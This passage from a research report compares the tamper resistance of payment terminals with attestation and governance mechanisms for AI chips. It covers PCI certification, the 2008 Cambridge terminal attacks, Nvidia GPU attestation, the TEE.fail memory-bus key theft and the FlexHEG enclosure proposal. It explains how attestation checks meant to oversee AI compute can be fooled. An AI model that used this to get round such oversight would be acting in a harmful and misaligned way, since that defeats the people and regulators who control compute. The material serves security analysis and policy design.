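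2. For a terminal with the identifier *d*, it calculates an initial key, *K* = *f*(*B*, *d*), and loads only *K* into the terminal. The function *f* works in one direction, so nobody can calculate *B* from *K*.
3. For payment number *i*, the terminal derives a new key from *K* and *i*, encrypts the PIN with it and then erases it.
4. The terminal sends *d* and *i* with the encrypted PIN, and the acquirer uses them to calculate the same key from *B*.

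A thief who breaks into one terminal can calculate the keys for its future payments, but can't decrypt PINs from its past payments or from any other terminal. Theft of the base key would be worse, because the thief could calculate the keys for every terminal whose keys come from it, but the base key never has to leave the acquirer's systems.

The acquirer also records which merchant has each terminal and pays the proceeds into that merchant's account. This account binding gives thieves little reason to charge stolen cards on a stolen terminal, because the money goes to the merchant. Criminals who tamper with terminals usually want card details and PINs instead.

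The binding fails if terminals share keys. In December 2015 Security Research Labs, a Berlin company, demonstrated this with a protocol then common in Germany. Many terminals used the same key, so the researchers could make their own terminal pass as a shop's and send refunds from the shop's account.

### How PCI scores an attack

A manufacturer submits its terminal to a laboratory that PCI SSC recognises. If the terminal passes, PCI SSC adds it to a public list of approved devices. Shop terminals, keypads that go into other machines and unattended terminals had separate programmes until 2010. Version 3 of the standard merged them, according to PCI SSC's *Point of Interaction (POI) Modular Security Requirements v4.1* (2015).

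PCI SSC accepts that someone with enough time can defeat almost any physical barrier. It says it aims to make fraud less likely and limit the consequences, at a cost that manufacturers can bear. Laboratories therefore estimate how much effort an attack needs by assigning points for factors such as time, expertise and equipment.

The score, called attack potential, covers two stages. In identification, the attacker works out how to defeat that model of terminal. In exploitation, the attacker uses the method on a particular terminal. The standard sets a minimum for the two stages together and another for exploitation alone. Without the exploitation minimum, a terminal could pass because an attack was hard to invent, even if anyone could copy it cheaply, as people did with the Xbox 360's modchips.

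| What the attacker is after | Minimum total score | Minimum for exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Keys that protect PINs | 35 | 15 |
| Keys that protect card details | 26 | 13 |
| PINs typed on the keypad | 26 | 13 |
| Data passing through the chip reader | 20 | 10 |
| Card details from a magnetic strip or contactless card | 16 | 8 |

These are the minimums in version 6.1. The points don't convert to a fixed amount of money or time, so a score of 26 doesn't mean that an attack costs a particular sum. The older Visa scheme did specify a sum, which made it easier for outsiders to check.

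### The Cambridge study of 2008

In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) tested two of the most widely used terminals in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, which they bought online for less than $20 each. Visa had approved both models under rules that required a terminal to meet at least one of four criteria. Either defeating the tamper detection had to cost more than $25,000 per terminal, or inserting a bug to steal PINs had to cost more than $25,000, take more than ten hours or trigger the detection. The researchers concluded that neither terminal met any of the four criteria.

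Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson needed a bent paper clip for the Ingenico terminal and a needle for the Dione, and with practice could attach either in minutes. Recording and analysing the payments took some skill in digital design and "a couple hundred pounds' worth of equipment", according to *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*. That was about $400 at the time, less than a fiftieth of the required sum.

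The attack targeted the connection between the terminal and the chip on the customer's card, not the bank's keys, which both terminals protected fairly well. The card sent its details over this connection and the terminal sent back the PIN, both unencrypted. The sensors guarded other parts of the terminal but left this connection within reach. On the Ingenico, an attacker could hide a bug in a covered compartment at the back, where a customer holding the terminal would not see it.

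A criminal could use the stolen data because British cards still had a magnetic strip, and the chip contained a copy of the strip's data. With that copy and the PIN, the criminal could make a card without a chip and withdraw cash abroad, or from some machines in Britain. Banks could have issued cards that accepted encrypted PINs, but chose cheaper ones, saving perhaps $1 on each of 70 million accounts. Visa also recommended in 2002 that banks change a security code in the chip's copy, so that they could recognise a strip made from it. The researchers found that banks were still issuing cards without this change in February 2008.

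They repeated the attack for the BBC programme *Newsnight* in a London shop, with the permission of the owner and of the journalist whose card they used. The terminal's tamper detection did not respond.

Drimer and colleagues also described an attack they had not built, in which a criminal inserts a very thin circuit into the card slot. The attack would avoid all the sensors and need no help from the shop's staff. The researchers doubted that any small, cheap terminal could keep such a circuit out.

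Even a perfect enclosure would not stop a relay attack. Drimer and Murdoch had already built equipment that passed messages between a customer's card and a distant terminal. In their example, a customer pays £2 at a dishonest parking machine in London while an accomplice uses the customer's card's answers to buy $20,000 of casino chips in Macao. The terminal in Macao is genuine and its keys are safe. One defence they proposed was to measure how long the card takes to answer, which is also the basis of delay-based location verification for AI chips.

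### Why certification missed the flaw

The laboratories should have been able to find this weakness, because a survey of terminal security had already described this class of attack. Other researchers had carried out the survey, mostly in 2005, with help from Ingenico's engineers.

Drimer and colleagues put much of the blame on how the payment system divided up the work. An industry insider told them that individual components met or exceeded good practice, but that their designers received no guidance on how the components fitted into the whole system. Whether the card connection needed physical protection depended on the kind of cards banks issued. An engineer trying to find this out faced more than 3,600 pages of specifications and test documents, and some banks' choices were confidential.

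The laboratories also had a reason to be lenient, because manufacturers chose and paid them. Licensing bodies were supposed to maintain standards, but the researchers knew of none that had withdrawn a laboratory's licence. The test reports were secret, so a careless laboratory risked little embarrassment. The Cambridge study was the first open evaluation of any of the more than 200 types of terminal that manufacturers had offered in Europe.

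The Ingenico terminal had a second approval from APACS, the British banks' trade association, which described it as "Common Criteria Evaluated". Common Criteria is an international scheme for testing security products, and governments supervise its certificates. GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that ran the scheme in the United Kingdom, explained that this terminal had been evaluated but not certified. No government body had supervised the evaluation. APACS had approved the terminal based on a secret report from a laboratory it refused to name.

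The researchers acknowledged that the laboratories' task might have been impossible if no affordable terminal could protect the card connection. That would excuse the engineers more than the certifiers, who could have refused approval or told the banks to encrypt the PIN.

### How the manufacturers and certifiers replied

The researchers sent a draft to Visa, APACS, GCHQ and both manufacturers in November 2007. Most substantive replies came only when the BBC was about to broadcast its programme the following February. APACS denied that the evaluations were defective and refused to withdraw the terminals. It argued that tampering was harder than the researchers described, that criminals had simpler methods, and that banks had quickly detected the few cases in Britain. VeriFone, which by then owned the Dione product, referred the researchers to APACS, Visa and GCHQ. Visa and Ingenico did not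 answer the researchers' questions.

GCHQ said it would object if anyone falsely called a product "certified", but not if they called it "evaluated". The only visible correction after the study appeared was on the Common Criteria website, where the operators renamed the public list of certified products, confusingly titled "List of Evaluated Products".

Criminals were already profiting from tampering, though APACS was probably right that many had easier options. *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2009) lists several cases. In 2006 Shell withdrew chip terminals from its British petrol stations after a fraud involving tampering. In August 2008 Irish police caught criminals who had posed as service engineers and put Bluetooth bugs in supermarket terminals. A court convicted one man of a £2 million fraud based on tampered terminals, with the potential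 for another £16 million.

In October 2008 police exposed a larger operation in which criminals had added mobile-phone modules to terminals during or soon after manufacture. The modules periodically sent card details and PINs to Pakistan. A merchant who compared such a terminal with its condition on delivery would have found no change, because the module was already inside when it arrived.

Drimer and colleagues proposed that certification bodies pay outsiders $10,000 or $100,000, depending on the evaluation level, for finding flaws in approved products. Bodies that licensed careless laboratories would then lose money, and researchers would have a reason to look for flaws.

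### What later standards changed

Version 6.1 covers the connection that the Cambridge researchers tapped. A terminal must either encrypt the PIN on its way to the chip reader or keep it inside a protected area throughout. The card slot must be in the customer's full view, so that any wires running out of it are visible, and must not have room for a card and a foreign object at the same time.

This last rule is aimed at thin circuits like the one the researchers had imagined. Criminals did build such circuits, and in January 2017 Canadian police reported finding four in card readers at a shop in Coquitlam, British Columbia.

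Grant Thornton, an accounting and consulting firm, links the changes in version 5 to outdated firmware and to attacks that infer secrets from signs such as power use. It adds that PCI laboratories began testing manufacturers' security during production and supply. Version 6.1 still describes the information about this stage as "not currently validated", so it is unclear how thoroughly laboratories check it. Since version 6, approval of a terminal's firmware has lasted only three years, so manufacturers must keep submitting it for tests.

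PCI SSC published version 7.0 in May 2025, changing 59 requirements (Malone 2025). It raises the minimum strength of a terminal's most important keys from 112 to 128 bits (Ingenico 2026). Manufacturers may now also make terminals more useful, and more like phones, by letting merchants install apps from other developers, provided the terminal isolates them.

Version 7.0 also relaxes the rule about erasing keys by letting some survive tampering if extracting them would destroy the component that uses them and if the keys wouldn't reveal earlier messages. This should reduce the risk from a false alarm while leaving little for a thief to steal.

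New rules reach shops slowly. The consultancy UHY notes that PCI SSC extended the expiry date of version 5 approvals in 2025, so merchants can keep using an older design for longer.

Public tests since 2008 only partly support these changes. In December 2020 researchers Aleksei Stennikov and Timur Yunusov described flaws in older Verifone and Ingenico terminals, including default passwords, that could let an attacker run unauthorised code. Both makers issued fixes. In January 2024 STM Cyber, a Polish security firm, reported that someone with physical access could take over the part of certain PAX terminals that ran Android apps. The attacker could change payment data, such as the amount, before it reached the secure processor, but the firm did not break that processor. PAX had already released fixes.

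The PAX result suggests that separating the secure processor from the apps was worthwhile. But both teams mainly examined software, and neither repeated the Cambridge attack on a terminal approved under version 7. Their work therefore gives little basis for estimating how much more a physical attack would now cost.

Changes to the cards may have helped as much as changes to the terminals. A copied magnetic stripe is less useful when the chip contains a different security code, and useless where banks refuse stripe transactions. Mastercard plans to remove the stripe from all its cards by 2033.

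### When a phone becomes the terminal

Merchants can now also take card payments on an ordinary phone. The customer taps a card on the phone and, for larger payments, types a PIN on its screen. PCI SSC's standard for this is Mobile Payments on COTS (MPoC), where COTS means "commercial off-the-shelf". The phone has no sensors that erase payment keys when someone opens it, and the merchant may have installed anything on it. Intertek (2023), a testing company, calls such phones "inherently untrusted".

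PCI SSC (2022) published the first version of MPoC in November 2022. The current version, 1.1, dates from 26 November 2024, according to Fime, another testing company. MPoC builds on two older standards. One let customers type a PIN on a phone but required a separate card reader, and the other let them tap a card but not enter a PIN. PCI SSC began retiring both in May 2026, according to its *Announcement of Sunset Periods for the PCI SPoC and PCI CPoC Standards* (2026).

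The older standard for tapping cards, PCI SSC's *Contactless Payments on COTS (CPoC) Security and Test Requirements* (2019), sets out the basic sequence:

1. The merchant downloads the payment app, which opens a secure connection to the payment company's server.
2. The app sends measurements of itself and of the phone. The server compares them with a record of acceptable hardware, software and settings.
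3. If the phone passes, the app receives its payment keys.
4. When a customer taps a card, the app reads the details, encrypts them and sends them for processing.
5. The server continues to check the phone and to look for suspicious payments, and can act on what it finds.

A new phone therefore holds no payment keys until the server has checked it. If researchers find a serious flaw in a version of Android, the payment company can start refusing phones running it without recalling anything. A laboratory's approval of a dedicated terminal can't change this quickly.

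The server has to assess the phone using evidence the phone supplies. This evidence can include a Play Integrity verdict and the app's own checks for rooting, altered code and tools that inspect a running program. An attacker who controls the phone will try to make these checks pass falsely. Promon, which sells app protection software, quotes a warning in MPoC that compromising them "may be the same as effectively disabling security checks".

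MPoC therefore sets a minimum resistance score of 25 points. Promon says this minimum applies in five places, including the app's stored code and data, the keys it protects with software, and the monitoring component. According to Guardsquare's *4 Impacts of MPoC on Mobile Payment App Security*, MPoC is the first of PCI SSC's standards for phone-based payments to set such minimums.

A phone's score of 25 can't be compared directly with a terminal keypad's 26, because the two standards use different scoring methods. CPoC's score for software depends partly on whether the attacker is holding the phone or working remotely, and on how well the server monitors the phone. A payment company can therefore raise its score through good monitoring, even if the phone itself is no harder to open.

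Monitoring works best when every payment goes through the server immediately. CPoC prohibited offline payments partly for this reason. MPoC allows merchants to store payments offline under rules that PCI SSC revised in version 1.1. This helps merchants with poor reception, but the payment company may learn that a phone is compromised only after the customer has left with the goods.

Under MPoC, PCI SSC approves payment software, monitoring services and complete systems separately, so one company can build the app while another checks the phones. The provider of the complete system is still responsible for ensuring that it meets every requirement. This answers part of the Cambridge criticism, because somebody has to examine how the components work together.

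MPoC is too new to have a long record against criminals. Fime reported in 2025 that the first certifications were complete, about three years after the standard appeared. The companies that explain MPoC most fully also sell tests or protective software, and they describe how to pass certification but don't report how much fraud occurs afterward.

The CPoC standard's stated aim was to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile. The standard acknowledges that a government or someone seeking fame may spend more on an attack than the stolen money would justify.

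### Merchant checks, limits and inspections

Before an acquirer opens an account for a merchant, it checks who owns the business, what the business sells and where the money will go. It can also consult Mastercard's list of merchants that other acquirers have dropped for reasons such as fraud. An entry stays on the list for five years, so a dishonest merchant can't simply move to another acquirer under the same name.

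These checks have the same weakness as know-your-customer checks on chip buyers. Drimer and colleagues observed that criminals could easily set up fake merchants. But an acquirer keeps some power over a merchant after the checks, because it handles the money from every sale. It can delay payment, hold back a reserve against future losses or close the account. A chip maker that has already received full payment has no comparable power over its customer.

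Payment and withdrawal limits reduce what a criminal can gain from each card. Under CPoC, merchants could accept a tapped card only for payments small enough not to need a PIN, as Guardsquare explains. Banks also limit daily cash withdrawals. To steal a large sum, the criminal has to use many cards, which creates more evidence.

Banks can use that evidence to find a tampered terminal without examining it. If 200 customers report fraud and nearly all of them recently paid at the same petrol station, investigators know to check that station's terminals. This method works even when the sensors have failed, but only after some customers have lost money and complained. It works less well if criminals wait months before using the cards, or if banks don't believe the customers.

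PCI SSC's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) requires merchants to keep an up-to-date list of their terminals, inspect them periodically for signs of tampering or substitution, and train staff to recognise both. A list of serial numbers helps expose a swapped terminal, and trained staff are more likely to question an unexpected engineer. WithPCI, a website that reproduces the standard's text, gives the example of finding a card skimmer, a device criminals attach to a terminal to copy cards. An external inspection would probably miss a bug in the Ingenico's compartment.

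These duties don't extend to merchants' phones and tablets, though PCI SSC (2025) recommends the same inspections for them. Looking at the outside of a phone reveals little about its software, so the payment company's server has to do most of the checking.

### Who pays for fraud

PCI SSC writes the standards, but the card companies decide who must follow them and what happens to those who don't. The terminal standard covers a device only until it receives its first payment keys or reaches the place where it will first be used. After that, responsibility passes to the acquirer and its agents, including merchants, under the card companies' rules.

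When a customer disputes a payment, the customer's bank may reclaim the money from the acquirer, which usually takes it from the merchant. If the merchant has disappeared, the acquirer bears the loss, so it risks its own money when it accepts merchants carelessly.

Card companies also use these rules to push merchants towards better equipment. In October 2015 they changed the rules for most American shops so that the merchant's side generally bore the loss if someone used a counterfeit chip card at a terminal that couldn't read chips. Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at shops that had adopted chip terminals was 87 per cent lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. This drop can't be attributed to the rules or the chips alone, because the rules gave shops a reason to buy the terminals and the chips made cards harder to copy.

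In Britain in 2008, the incentives were worse. Merchants chose terminals from a list that banks had approved, but customers suffered if a terminal leaked a PIN. Drimer and colleagues reported that banks routinely accused such customers of carelessness, on the grounds that somebody had used the right card and PIN. Banks that could pass losses to customers had little reason to pay an extra dollar for a better card.

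European law has moved more of the risk to banks. Since 2018, EU rules have generally limited a customer's share of the loss from an unauthorised payment to €50, unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A bank's record that someone used the card doesn't automatically prove that the customer approved the payment or was negligent.

### How much the hardware contributes

The Cambridge study is good evidence that tamper-resistant hardware was not the main reason the payment system kept working. Two of Britain's most common terminals were far less tamper-resistant than required, yet banks left them in service and the system did not collapse. Limits, fraud detection and the inconvenience of using copied cards abroad must have contained some of the damage. Customers also bore some of the losses, which makes the system look more successful than it was.

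Most card fraud didn't involve a shop terminal. British banks recorded £169.8 million of counterfeit card fraud in 2008, and nearly twice as much fraud from purchases by phone, post and internet. Chips had reduced the use of counterfeit cards within Britain, and criminals had moved to countries and sales channels that didn't use chips, a shift that a better terminal enclosure would not have prevented.

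The hardware still helped in a way that the other measures could not easily replace, probably mainly by keeping attacks small enough for the banks' other defences to handle. Both terminals in the study protected the bank's keys fairly well, and because each terminal had separate keys, breaking one did not help a criminal break another. Tampering therefore spread slowly, which gave fraud investigators time to find it.

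Phone-based terminals will provide a better test of the tamper-responsive case, because they remove it but keep the merchant checks, fraud detection and contracts. If fraud on phones stays close to fraud on dedicated terminals, the case was preventing less fraud than its certification suggests. Card companies would have to compare similar merchants and payments, since a market trader selling £5 lunches attracts different criminals from a jeweller.

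## AI chips: what their attestation keys prove and how they have been attacked

Nvidia, which designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, puts a secret key in each of its recent data-centre chips. It doesn't promise to protect that key from an expert who takes the chip apart, whereas a payment terminal erases its keys when someone opens the case. Nvidia designed its attestation for companies that rent chips in somebody else's data centre and want to hide their data from the operator, but a regulator would use the same keys to check up on the operator.

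The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and their attestation is part of confidential computing, which protects data while a computer is working on it. Nvidia brought confidential computing to its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in the newer Blackwell generation. Nvidia publishes overviews but leaves much of the design undocumented. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the design from patents, Nvidia's published driver code and experiments on an H100.

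### From the fused key to the signed report

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique device identity key into fuses inside each GPU, and nobody can change it afterwards. According to Gu and colleagues, only one of the chip's internal security processors can read the key.

A second key, the attestation key, signs reports about the GPU's state. The GPU derives this key from the secret in its fuses and from measurements of its firmware, so the key changes if the firmware does. The device identity key then signs a certificate for the new attestation key, linking that key to the GPU.

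Five certificates connect a report to Nvidia:

| Certificate | Its part in the chain | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Contains the public key for checking reports | The GPU |
| Device identity | Identifies this GPU as a genuine Nvidia product | The GPU |
| Provisioner | Belongs to the Nvidia authority that certified the GPU | Nvidia's driver |
| Model | Links the provisioner to the root | Nvidia's driver |
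| Root | Anchors the whole chain | The verifier's own copy |

The driver supplies a root certificate too, but the verifier replaces it with its own copy in case someone has tampered with the driver. The check then runs as follows:

1. The verifier checks the signatures in the chain and asks Nvidia's online service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
2. It requests a report, which the GPU signs with the attestation key. The report has 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration, and identifies the versions of the driver and firmware.
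3. The verifier downloads Nvidia's signed lists of approved values for those versions.
4. It compares the 64 records with the lists. If everything matches, the customer can mark the GPU as ready for confidential work.

This arrangement avoids the worst weakness of Android's old factory keys, which many devices shared. A thief who extracts one GPU's key can impersonate only that GPU, and Nvidia can revoke the key without affecting 100,000 other owners. Google hides which phone signed an attestation, but Nvidia's device identity certificate is unique to one GPU, as a register of chips would require.

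### The server's processor and its separate signature

A GPU can't provide confidential computing alone. It also depends on the server's main processor, which runs the operating system and sends the GPU its work. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that this processor must support Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. Both technologies create a confidential virtual machine, an isolated part of the server whose memory the processor encrypts so that the operator's software can't read it. The customer's programs run inside this virtual machine and control the GPU from there.

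The processor has its own attestation key, which it uses to sign a statement that includes measurements of the virtual machine's software at launch. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the customer checks this statement together with the GPU's report. Intel offers an online service that verifies the processor's statement, forwards the GPU's report to Nvidia's service, and returns both verdicts in one reply.

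However, the service collects the two pieces of evidence independently. The GPU's signature proves that a genuine Nvidia chip produced the report. The customer relies on the software in the virtual machine, and therefore on the processor's signature, for assurance that this GPU is the one doing the customer's work.

### What the report leaves out

Like other attestation reports, the GPU's report doesn't show where the device is, who is using it or for what purpose. Two H100s with the same firmware, one in Malaysia and one in China, would produce the same 64 measurements.

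The processor's statement reveals a little more about the work because it includes a measurement of what the virtual machine contained at launch. A regulator could in principle approve only certain virtual machines. But a virtual machine general enough for ordinary research can load almost any program after launch, including one for a forbidden training run.

Large training runs also need many GPUs together, and attestation covers the connections between them poorly. In Nvidia's multi-GPU mode for Hopper, data passes between the GPUs unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts those links and lets one virtual machine use up to eight GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) tested a recent Blackwell system, the B300, and found that a customer could check each GPU's mode and the general health of the network between them. The customer could not yet get signed evidence of the software that manages this network,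 its configuration, or the routes that data takes through it. A regulator trying to count the chips working on one model would need such evidence for thousands of GPUs.

### Whom confidential computing is meant to stop

Confidential computing assumes that the operator's software may be hostile. In the threat model Gu and colleagues describe, an attacker may control the server's operating system, intercept traffic between the processor and the GPU, try to install different firmware, or unplug the GPU and attach it elsewhere. Even then, the customer's data should stay secret and unaltered. The scheme doesn't guarantee that the machine will keep running, so the operator can still switch it off.

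The design is hard for outsiders to check, but their tests have been fairly encouraging. Gu and colleagues scanned about four million positions in the H100's control registers, through which a server normally manages the GPU. With confidential computing on, 99.78 per cent returned zero, but 1,042 positions still returned some other value. They asked Nvidia what those positions do. They also found that some information about commands to the GPU travelled unencrypted, which could let an operator follow the GPU's activity or disturb the order of commands. None of the findings, which they reported to Nvidia, exposed the device identity key.

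Protection against physical attack is more limited. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, Nvidia intends to stop "basic physical attacks" but not "sophisticated physical attacks", such as cutting open a GPU to probe its internal wiring.

These limits are reasonable for a tenant, who can choose a cloud company with guards, cameras and a reputation to lose. A regulator has no such choice, because the company under inspection owns the machine, employs the guards and may have bought the chips to break the rules. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that chip governance has to treat users as possible attackers. It calls for researchers to retest existing security components under that assumption, since engineers designed them for other threats. Console makers have treated users as possible attackers from the start.

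### TEE.fail

In October 2025 a group from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company, van Schaik LLC, announced that it had stolen attestation keys from Intel server processors. *TEE.fail*, the paper by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, names the attack after the trusted execution environment (TEE), the general term for a protected area such as a confidential virtual machine. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, and hobbyists could buy the parts second-hand. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000.

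The attack requires physical access to the server. It exploits a weakness in how the processor encrypts data on its way to memory. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data in the same place always looks the same when encrypted, and someone who can watch the traffic can recognise repetitions. Intel's earlier scheme for desktop computers didn't have this weakness, but it protected only 512 megabytes. Intel gave up some protection to cover a terabyte of server memory.

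The stolen keys came from machines that Intel's checks rated "UpToDate", its highest level of trust, so the owners had not neglected any updates. An attacker with such a key can sign a false statement about any computer. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice, lists three affected families of server processor. The oldest went on sale in January 2023, so the defence had lasted less than three years. On AMD's processors, Chuang and colleagues took signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, which is a serious loss for the customer but different from taking the processor's attestation key.

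Estimates of the time needed vary. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, quotes an estimate of three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey by a developer whose company uses such hardware, gives about 15. Even 15 minutes is short enough for a dishonest technician to do this during a night shift.

### How the attack got past the GPU check

Without stealing an Nvidia key, the researchers forged the statement from the server's processor and presented it with a genuine GPU report from a different computer. The check passed even though the work was running with no protection. They demonstrated this on two applications that used software from Phala, a company that rents out confidential computing. One application hosts programmers' notebooks, and the other lets users chat with a language model.

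This attack combined a key stolen from the processor with a relayed GPU report. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* quotes the researchers as saying that Nvidia's scheme uses confidential virtual machines as its trust anchor. Once an attacker can fake the virtual machine, a truthful report from a GPU no longer shows who is using that GPU or for what.

TEE.fail doesn't help anyone forge proof that a particular GPU still exists and can answer an inspector's challenge, because the GPU signs its answer with a key that the attack did not compromise. But if the inspector wants proof that the GPU is running an approved program, the evidence comes through the server's processor, and an operator with $1,000 of equipment can falsify it. That price would not deter smugglers operating on the scale alleged in the New York case.

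### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation because physical attacks were out of scope. Intel said that the research did not change its earlier statement to the same effect. It also told the researchers that an update could not repair the memory encryption of existing processors. The weakness will therefore last as long as the hardware, like the flaws in the permanent code of older iPhones and the first Nintendo Switch.

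Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model" these protections are supposed to address. The processor makers had stated this limit in their technical documents, and a customer who read them would have known to choose a trustworthy data centre. But the makers also sell the technology as a way to avoid trusting the cloud operator, who has physical access.

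In Nvidia's own documentation from August 2025, two months before the announcement, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed among Nvidia's goals preventing a device attached to a server's memory connections from leaking data. They also explained that processor makers provide the protection for the server's memory. Nvidia was thus relying on Intel and AMD for a defence that both companies exclude from their promises.

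The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reported no evidence that criminals had used the attack, and said that software countermeasures existed but were likely to be expensive. As with consoles, the absence of known attacks doesn't rule out secret ones.

### The GPU's own key

An attacker who wants to impersonate a GPU has to extract the secret stored in its fuses. Tee and Happel think this may be possible with focused ion beams, which can cut and alter microscopic circuits, or with laser microscopes (*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, 2026). They cite research on other chips, not an attack on an Nvidia GPU. Gu and colleagues are more doubtful because cutting into a modern GPU's many dense layers is likely to ruin it.

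The risk of ruining the GPU makes key extraction much less useful to smugglers. To hide a GPU's removal, a smuggler needs the working GPU abroad and its key at home, where something else can use the key to answer the regulator's challenges. The attack would have to leave the GPU intact, and the smuggler would have to repeat it for every GPU, since each has a different key. Sony's PlayStation 5 was more exposed because many consoles shared the same boot keys. But the GPUs' protection depends on extraction remaining slow and destructive, and O'Gara and colleagues note that the necessary microscopes and ion beams are getting cheaper.

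New attacks on GPUs continue to appear. In May 2026, *GPUBreach* described a way for one program to read another program's data in the memory of a workstation GPU. In a test with 1,000 encryption key exchanges, the attack recovered the victim's private key 44 times, but these were temporary keys that a program had placed in ordinary GPU memory. The device identity key is in fuses that a separate security processor protects, so reading the memory should not reveal it.

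### Naming the machine's owner

The main response to TEE.fail has been to establish who has custody of a server, because the chip makers can't repair the hardware. Companies that had accepted any computer with a valid attestation were the most exposed. Many of them run blockchain services, where strangers contribute machines from anywhere, including their homes. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every such network that published a response either already had other admission controls or added them. Chuang and colleagues report that some now check whether a server is in a known cloud data centre, and that others are working on lists of individual processors in secure places.

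The survey uses Google's confidential virtual machines to show why this was necessary. Google publishes their start-up software, so anyone can run it on a suitable Intel server outside Google's data centre. The attestation will look just like one from inside, because nothing in it carries Google's signature. Google was reportedly working on a remedy.

A more general proposal from Intel, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, July 2026), drafts a format for a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. A verifier could match the identifier in the machine's attestation to this statement and learn the owner's name without relying on the machine to report it. If the owner resets the machine, it gets a new identifier and the old statement stops working, which limits the use of keys stolen before the reset.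 The survey, written before all the tools were available, found no equivalent for AMD.

Proof of Cloud, a joint project of several companies, sends people to inspect a server and confirm which provider controls it. The survey's author considered the project to be at an early stage and hard to scale, because someone has to verify every processor. More automated versions had been proposed but not built, and the project's promised public register was not yet searchable.

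Both schemes suit a tenant who trusts the named company, such as a bank that trusts the guards at Google's data centres. A regulator investigating a data centre would learn only that the machine belongs to the company it already suspects. Intel's statement could still serve as a form of account binding, since it provides a signed link between hardware and a legal owner, but it wouldn't show that the owner hadn't tampered with the hardware.

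### Enclosures with a guarantee processor

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design, called FlexHEG, which would seal the AI chip in a case that destroys the chip's secrets when someone breaks in. The case would also contain all the chip's memory and an additional "guarantee processor". Everything entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, which could check claims about the chip's work and sign the result.

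For example, a company could prove that it had used less than an agreed amount of computing to train a model, without revealing the exact amount or how the model works. The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, such as refusing to run a very large training job without a licence. Owners might have to install a firmware update about every three months to keep the chip working. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source so that rival governments could examine it before relying on it.

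If the sensors detected a break-in, the enclosure would erase the signing key and other secrets. A stricter version could also blow many tiny fuses in the AI chip, permanently disabling it. The designers keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Otherwise, a government would have to worry that a rival could disable its data centres with one command.

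FlexHEG should reduce the weakness that TEE.fail exposed, because the guarantee processor would do the job that the server's processor does now. Its memory would be inside the sealed enclosure, so an attacker could not simply attach a cheap device to the memory connections. This protection depends on the enclosure resisting tampering, and Petrie and colleagues want it to resist even governments.

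O'Gara and colleagues distinguish several standards of protection. A tamper-proof device withstands every relevant attacker, given their skills and budget. A tamper-resistant device makes the attack too expensive for some of them, and a tamper-evident device only lets an inspector quickly notice interference. By these definitions, the payment terminals that the Cambridge researchers opened with a paper clip were barely resistant. Calling a chip enclosure tamper-proof is a much stronger claim, and it is meaningless unless one specifies the attacker.

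AI chips are hard to seal against tampering because they use hundreds of watts, and the heat has to escape without leaving an opening for a probe. Technicians also need to replace faulty parts. Tamper sensors need power, so the enclosure might need a battery or a continuous supply even during shipping. One alternative derives the key from tiny physical irregularities in the enclosure. Breaking in would change them, so the chip could no longer reconstruct the key, even if it had no power during the break-in.

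False alarms would be costly. Suppose one enclosure in 10,000 gave a false alarm each month. A shop with three payment terminals would probably never see one. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, each in its own enclosure, would have about ten a month, and each could interrupt a training run or, in the strictest version, destroy an expensive chip.

As of April 2025, FlexHEG was a proposal with several unsolved technical problems. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible but expected early versions to be less secure and to enforce simpler rules. Nvidia and its competitors keep selling chips without FlexHEG enclosures, and a change to the chip itself may take years to reach production, so O'Gara and colleagues favour measures that owners could add to existing hardware.

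### Audits on the FIPS model

O'Gara and colleagues also suggest routine audits against standards such as the US government's Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS). FIPS 140 sets four levels of security for devices that hold secret keys. The upper levels require devices to respond to intrusion, for instance by erasing their keys, and some commercial products that store keys for banks already do this. A version for AI hardware would need extra rules for chips that run fast and hot, and for attacks that infer secrets from signs such as power use.

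Such a standard would give buyers and regulators a specific requirement to demand. At present, makers can define "sophisticated physical attacks" however they prefer. If laboratories had been required to test server processors against an attacker with $1,000 and an hour alone with the machine, TEE.fail would have counted as a failure of the processors instead of being out of scope.

A laboratory can approve a new enclosure design by testing a few samples, but only a visit can show whether a particular company has opened the enclosures it bought. Visits work best for tamper-evident hardware and for companies that care about being caught. If an inspector comes every January, an operator could open a chip in February and use its key until the next visit. An operator willing to break off relations with the regulator might not mind being discovered.

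Like the enclosures, this was still an idea for research when O'Gara and colleagues published it in 2025. They said it needed extensive work on the details and on how much confidence it could provide. Britain's experience with payment terminals suggests that some of those details will not be technical, such as who pays the laboratory and who may read its report.

### Identifying a chip by its fingerprint

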